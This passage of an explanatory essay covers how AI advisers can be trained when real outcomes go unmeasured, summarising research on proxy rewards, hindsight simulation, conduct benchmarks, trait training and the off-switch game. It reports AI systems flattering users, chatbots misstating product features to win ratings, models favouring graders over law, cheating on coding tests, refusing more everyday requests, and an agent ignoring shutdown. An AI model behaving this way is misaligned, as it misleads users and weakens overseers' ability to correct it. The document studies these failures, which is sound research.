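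OpenAI said it had made several changes that each looked useful on its own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for flattery and decided to go ahead. It later said this was the wrong decision and that it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

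The flattery was obvious, so people complained publicly and this mistake was corrected within days. If an adviser flattered people only about careers that would suit them badly, they would still thank it and would have much less to complain about.

### When a proxy is good enough

A crude proxy can still do good if the agent doesn't pursue it too far, so developers needn't avoid proxies altogether. In the square-root example, rewarding money alone helps a user who starts at 1 and 9 until she reaches 5 and 5. After that her gains shrink, but she ends up worse off than she began only if the agent pushes her beyond 9 and 1.

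Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call "Goldilocks' law", in their 2026 paper. However little information a reward may contain about what people want, some reward within that limit does better than acting without any information. This holds as long as designers restrict how hard the agent optimises, and some of the policies that looked equally good beforehand are in fact better than others. To restrict optimisation, developers can stop training early or penalise a model for moving too far from the one they started with. The law doesn't specify where to stop, so the company would have to measure how its users are doing, at least occasionally, to find the point at which value begins to fall.

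*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a way to combine several proxies. Designers list their objectives and keep asking why each one matters until they reach the most basic ones. For a self-driving car, for example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time. The designers then find measurable quantities for each basic objective and choose an inexpensive set that accounts for the rest. Like a surrogate, a measurement of a cause can replace a measurement of its effects only if the designers have the causes right.

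Finally, they set the weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical results. The career company might ask the bookkeeper whether she would accept five fewer hours a week with her children for an extra $8,000 a year. With two measures, each well-chosen question can halve the range of possible weights, so ten can reduce it to about a thousandth. Her answers reflect what she expects to prefer, which may differ from what she would prefer after living with the result.

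Shi and Knox also recommend choosing varied proxies, so that the only way to score well on all of them is to do something close to what the designers want. An adviser might get users more job offers by recommending jobs with high turnover, but that would hurt its score if the company also rewarded it for users still being in the job a year later. When an objective has no measurable proxy, they suggest breaking it into more concrete parts or, failing that, redefining it, though redefining it could remove the part that was hard to measure.

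Adding a measure doesn't help if the formula combines it badly. Suppose the company rewards 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*, so that family time now counts. A split of 5 and 5 scores 5 points, but 10 and 0 scores 6, so the adviser still cuts family time to zero. To prevent this, each additional unit has to count for less than the one before. Designers can arrange that by transforming the measures before adding them.

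If the company rewards √*a* + 0.5√*b*, which gives family time half the weight it should have, the reward is highest at *a* = 8 and *b* = 2. The value to the user is then 4.24, compared with 3.16 when the company leaves family time out and 4.47 at best. Even with the wrong weight, including family time avoids more than four-fifths of the loss from leaving it out.

A company might refuse to measure family life because any number would be crude or because asking seems intrusive. These can be good reasons, but if the company still trains the adviser on pay, it has given family life a weight of zero. A crude measure is better than none only if the adviser can't easily inflate it. If the adviser could raise reported family time by sending the survey just after school holidays, the number could rise while users spent less time with their children.

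## Training and oversight when the outcome does not report back

A company that can't measure an outcome like family life in time has to train its AI adviser without that feedback. Researchers have suggested simulating the consequences of advice, judging the adviser's conduct, testing whether good behaviour carries over to new requirements, and making the adviser unsure of its objective. Each approach still relies on some fact about people's lives that nobody has observed.

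### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

A user who rates advice as soon as she reads it has to guess how it will turn out. The adviser can influence her guess, so it can get a higher rating by being too optimistic. Similarly, an agent has an incentive to hide errors when raters see only part of what it did.

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to remove this incentive by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the conversation. The chatbot gives advice, a simulated user decides what to do, and a language model predicts what happens next. If that model doesn't see what the chatbot said, the chatbot's claims can't affect the prediction.

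The researchers tried this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the user chose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see a table listing the price and eight features of each option, but the user couldn't. She had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask the chatbot about it.

The researchers could calculate how well each choice served her. She scored 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that didn't meet her requirement. Otherwise, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. If she paid $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,200, she scored 0.8.

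The chatbots were small open models from Meta's Llama family, and a larger Llama model acted as the simulated user and evaluator. These are the shopping results for one chatbot, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| What the evaluator saw before rating | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| An outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
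| An outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced almost perfect satisfaction, but the simulated users' purchases scored an average of −0.71. A bad purchase scored −1 and nothing else scored below 0, so at least 71 percent of the users bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes correctly said that none of them did. Results for restaurants and courses followed the same pattern.

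Liang and colleagues also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item | 64% | 23% |

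The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The second ratings depended on true facts about the products, which makes this a fair test of a chatbot trained on simulated ratings. However, the researchers assigned the requirements, and nobody had to keep and use a television.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulator is inaccurate. The simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading her. When the chatbot's own, weaker model served as the simulator, true utility was still positive and only slightly lower, which supports their argument.

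But the chatbot still chooses what to recommend, and training will favour options whose outcomes the simulator overestimates. Suppose a simulator predicts that bookkeepers who retrain as nurses will rate their lives at 8 after five years, and that those who stay in office work will rate theirs at 6. If the true figures are 5 and 6, training will produce an adviser that recommends nursing, and people who follow its advice will rate their lives one point lower on average than if they had stayed in office work. This can happen even if the adviser is completely honest about what nursing involves. Running more simulations wouldn't help, because they would all share the same error.

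We can't learn much about this problem from the shopping test, because the researchers' table determined whether a television met the requirement. The course adviser is closer to the career example, but its score depended on price and on whether a course had a feature the user wanted, such as a certificate, not on whether she learned anything or found a job.

The paper's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover a wrong simulator either. It limits the error from ending a simulation after *N* steps, which is at most

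γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With yearly steps, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a whole future is worth at most 10 points. Stopping the simulation at *N* = 5 could shift a comparison between two policies by up to 5.3 points, and stopping at *N* = 20 by up to 1.1. These figures hold only if every simulated year is accurate. For a career, a longer simulation leaves out less but relies more on predictions about distant years, where the simulator is probably least reliable.

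### Judging conduct

Rather than predict outcomes, a company could check whether its adviser behaves well. A good adviser is honest, asks about the user's circumstances and leaves the decision to her. The transcript provides evidence of all three on the day of the conversation.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, presents 809 such checks, or metrics. They come from 26 benchmarks and cover subjects from mental health to careers and finance. Each metric describes an observable behaviour in a conversation and labels it beneficial or harmful. For example, guiding a student's reasoning so that she solves a problem herself counts as beneficial. People who propose new metrics have to justify them, for instance with published research.

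The researchers simulated 48,540 conversations with ten AI models, six per metric for each model, and had a language model judge them. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7 percent of evaluations and avoided undesirable ones in 53.1 percent. They did worst on learning and skill development, where those figures were 45.9 and 16.3 percent.

The best and worst models differed by 38.6 percentage points in avoiding undesirable behaviour and by 15.9 in showing desirable behaviour. The rankings also depended on how each part of the benchmark was weighted, so a company choosing the best model would first have to decide which behaviours matter most.

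Human experts reviewed some of the judgements, and their majority view agreed with the language model's 83.3 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, meaning that agreement was two-thirds of the way from chance (50 percent here) to perfect. The experts were checking whether the model had judged the behaviour correctly, so they could all agree that an answer supported learning without knowing whether anyone would learn from it.

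In the Turkish school experiment, students who used a tutoring chatbot that gave hints instead of answers did better on tests than students who used an ordinary chatbot, but no better than students who had no chatbot. The tutoring chatbot would probably also score better than the ordinary one on ImpactBench's learning metrics. Those scores would rank the two chatbots correctly, but they wouldn't show whether the better one helped students learn more than they would have without a chatbot.

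A conduct score is therefore a surrogate, and it can fail as other surrogates do. An adviser that asks a user thoughtful questions, explains the drawbacks of nursing and respects her decision would score well even if it relied on an outdated wage forecast.

### Training beneficial traits

If good conduct carried over from one kind of situation to another, a company wouldn't need a separate check for each one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether it does at OpenAI in 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks. They had a language model write difficult conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and business, along with criteria for a good response to each conversation.

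One model did 5 percent of its reinforcement learning on these conversations and the rest on ordinary training data. A comparison model used the same amount of computing power on ordinary data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety, honesty and helpfulness in health, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

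In another version, all the added conversations were about health. That model still did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. In tests with impossible programming tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40 percent. The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations, because when the researchers used the conversations from all twelve fields but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked.

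The trained model also became more cautious, refusing 2.7 percent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 percent. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models answered.

Alternatively, the model may have learned to recognise tests and behave well on them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the model did better on 14 of these. But the average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two sets test different things, so the gap doesn't prove that the model behaves better when it notices a test, but the smaller figure is probably a better guide to what users would experience.

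In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiments outside OpenAI, using open models and their own training data. They reproduced the core results on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on two other models. They suggest that their data may not have been good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

None of these tests followed people afterwards. Even HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, grades the answer and not the patient's health. Jagadeesh and colleagues also say that their traits don't settle which values an AI system should have. An adviser trained this way might tell the bookkeeper frankly how uncertain its advice is, which would be a benefit. But nobody has measured whether people who get such advice end up in better careers.

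It is also unclear what good conduct should aim at. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that a system trained to avoid a list of harms can still behave in many ways that are safe but do little to help anyone flourish. An example would be a career adviser that refused every difficult question. They would add positive aims, but those depend even more on knowing what helps people.

### Testing on requirements the adviser has not seen

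An adviser that meets many requirements that people can check might also meet some that they can't. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a way to test part of this idea. Designers write many specific requirements instead of a single reward. Each requirement has a way of scoring behaviour, a set of situations in which to score it, and a pass mark. The designers train the system on some requirements and test it on others left out of training.

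The pass marks prevent success in one area from hiding failure in another. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car learns to imitate human drivers. Its average score could rise because it copies them slightly better on wide, empty roads, even if it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. If hazards have their own pass mark, the car has to meet it however well it drives on empty roads.

The career company might require its adviser never to invent a vacancy, to mention night shifts to anyone considering nursing, and to suggest the same salary to Joan as to John. If the adviser met these requirements after training on quite different ones, it would probably have learned something more general than a list of rules.

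Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is necessary. In one procedure, the company draws *n* new requirements at random, tries the adviser on *k* cases of each, and accepts it only if it passes them all. If scores run from 0 to 1, it is enough to use

*n* = 2 ln(1/*δ*)/*ε* and *k* = ln 2/(2*m*²).

Here *ε* is the share of requirements that the company will let the adviser fail, *m* is how far the adviser must miss a pass mark for the failure to count, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of approving a bad adviser. With *ε* = *δ* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.1, the company would need 120 requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases. An adviser that clearly failed more than 5 percent of all requirements would then have at most a 5 percent chance of being approved. If the company used the results to improve the adviser, it would need new requirements for the next test.

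Some evidence suggests that improvements carry over to new tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents could see a model's results on several safety benchmarks while they worked. Their best methods also improved results on a benchmark they hadn't used, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure.

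### What held-out tests cannot reach

The guarantee applies only to the collection of requirements the company draws from. Every requirement in it needs a score, so "users are glad of their choice after five years" can't be included until somebody has asked them. If all the requirements concern what the adviser writes in a conversation, passing the unseen ones is evidence about its other conversations, but much weaker evidence about users' later lives. In the plant-watering experiment, what the robot had learned from visible rewards carried over to ordinary plants but not to cacti.

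Even if the collection includes an important requirement, random draws may miss it. Suppose five-year satisfaction is one of 100 equally likely requirements, and the adviser always fails it. The chance that 120 random draws all miss it is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30 percent. The guarantee would still be correct, because failing one requirement in 100 is within the 5 percent limit, however much that requirement matters. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a collection that represents what people want, and how many requirements a system must train on before we can expect it to meet others.

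An adviser might also pass every test because it has become good at working out what graders want. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI looked for this tendency by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a piece of code (style A) and EU law requires another (style B). In the second copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. Suppose the first copy used style A 70 percent of the time and the second used it 40 percent of the time. The 30-point gap would show how much the model favored what graders reward over what the law requires.

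When the researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, later versions sided with the grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find this effect. The effect may therefore depend on the model or on how developers train it.

Testing an adviser on held-out requirements would not reveal this tendency, because each requirement comes with a grader. The adviser might behave differently when it has no reason to expect a score, such as when it tells the bookkeeper how she will feel about nursing in ten years.

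### An adviser that is unsure what people want

The methods so far give the adviser a reward and rely on it being close enough to the outcome that matters. Another approach is to build an agent that is uncertain about its objective and learns it from people. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analysed a simple version, the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If the robot is unsure whether the action is good and expects the person to know, it does best by letting the person decide, even though the person may switch it off.

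Suppose a career adviser could enrol the bookkeeper in a nursing course and pay a deposit from her account. If nursing suits her, she gains 10 points, and if it doesn't, she loses 10. Asking her first takes time worth 1 point to her, and for now assume that she knows whether nursing would suit her.

| | Adviser thinks nursing is 60% likely to suit her | Adviser thinks it is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
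| Enrol her at once | 2 | 9 |
| Ask first | 5 | 8.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

At 60 percent, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points, because a "no" prevents the loss. The adviser therefore asks without needing a rule to do so. Above 90 percent, enrolling her straight away has a higher expected score than asking, so the adviser does that.

The bookkeeper has never been a nurse, so her answer may be wrong. If she is right only 70 percent of the time, asking her is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 points, which is no better than enrolling her at once. A few weekends of volunteering on a ward might subtract 2 points but make her answer right 90 percent of the time, which would bring the value to 3 points. The adviser should therefore suggest the weekends before doing anything that is hard to undo. Agents in monitored Markov decision processes likewise accept a penalty to see their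 reward, because the information can improve later choices.

Most of the evidence for this approach comes from mathematical models and small simulations. For example, the plant-watering robot became more careful with unfamiliar plants when researchers trained it against several guesses about the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that openness to correction was still a relative weakness of recent language models, though their training improved it. But a model can learn to accept correction as a habit, without any doubt about what people want, so this result doesn't test whether such doubt makes a model open to correction.

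### When the adviser becomes sure

Yudkowsky and others object that an uncertain agent defers to people only while it expects to learn something from them. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it will act on its own conclusions. This is a problem if those conclusions are wrong, because people's protests may no longer change them.

An agent can reach the wrong conclusions if it never considered what people actually want. Suppose the adviser believes that the bookkeeper wants either higher pay or a secure job. It thinks that nursing offers both, so neither answer would change its recommendation, and it has no reason to ask. If she most wants time with her children, it will be wrong however carefully it weighs the two possibilities. When she complains about working at weekends, it may treat the complaint as noise. In 2017, Ryan Carey used small examples to show that an agent of this kind can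 ignore an instruction to shut down if its designers gave it mistaken assumptions about rewards. Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme has a similar limit, because complaints can change only the weights on signals that the network already receives.

Designers could have the agent always assign some probability to wishes it hasn't thought of. A tiny probability would barely change its behavior, while a large one might make it ask about everything and never recommend a change of career. To find a reasonable level, the company would have to know how often confident advice turns out badly and how well people's answers predict what is good for them. The 70 percent used in the calculation above was an assumption.

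### Checking the methods against real lives

The company can't use five-year outcomes to reward each piece of advice, but it can use them to check whichever method it trains with:

| Method | What it could compare with users' answers after five years |
|---|---|
| Simulated consequences | The satisfaction that the simulator predicted for each kind of advice |
| Judging conduct | Whether randomly assigned users of an adviser with better conduct are more satisfied |
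| Held-out requirements | Whether advisers that pass the unseen requirements also leave more users satisfied |
| Uncertain objective | How often advice turned out well when the adviser was 90 percent sure of it |

Some of these checks need few answers. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2, 400 replies from people who retrained would give their average to within about 0.2 points. That is enough to show that a simulator is wrong if it predicts 8 when the true average is 5, provided the people who reply resemble those who don't. Testing the effect of better conduct can take thousands of replies for each of the two advisers compared. The held-out test needs the most data, because each adviser counts as only one data point on whether advisers that pass the requirements tend to have satisfied users.

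The company would also have to check on users of the adviser it trained with the method. A simulator that was accurate about earlier users' choices may be wrong about the choices a new adviser recommends, because training pushes the adviser toward choices the simulator overrates. The selective labels problem would remain.

No survey can provide this check for effects on later generations. The company could only assume that a method which worked for satisfaction after five years would also work for those effects.
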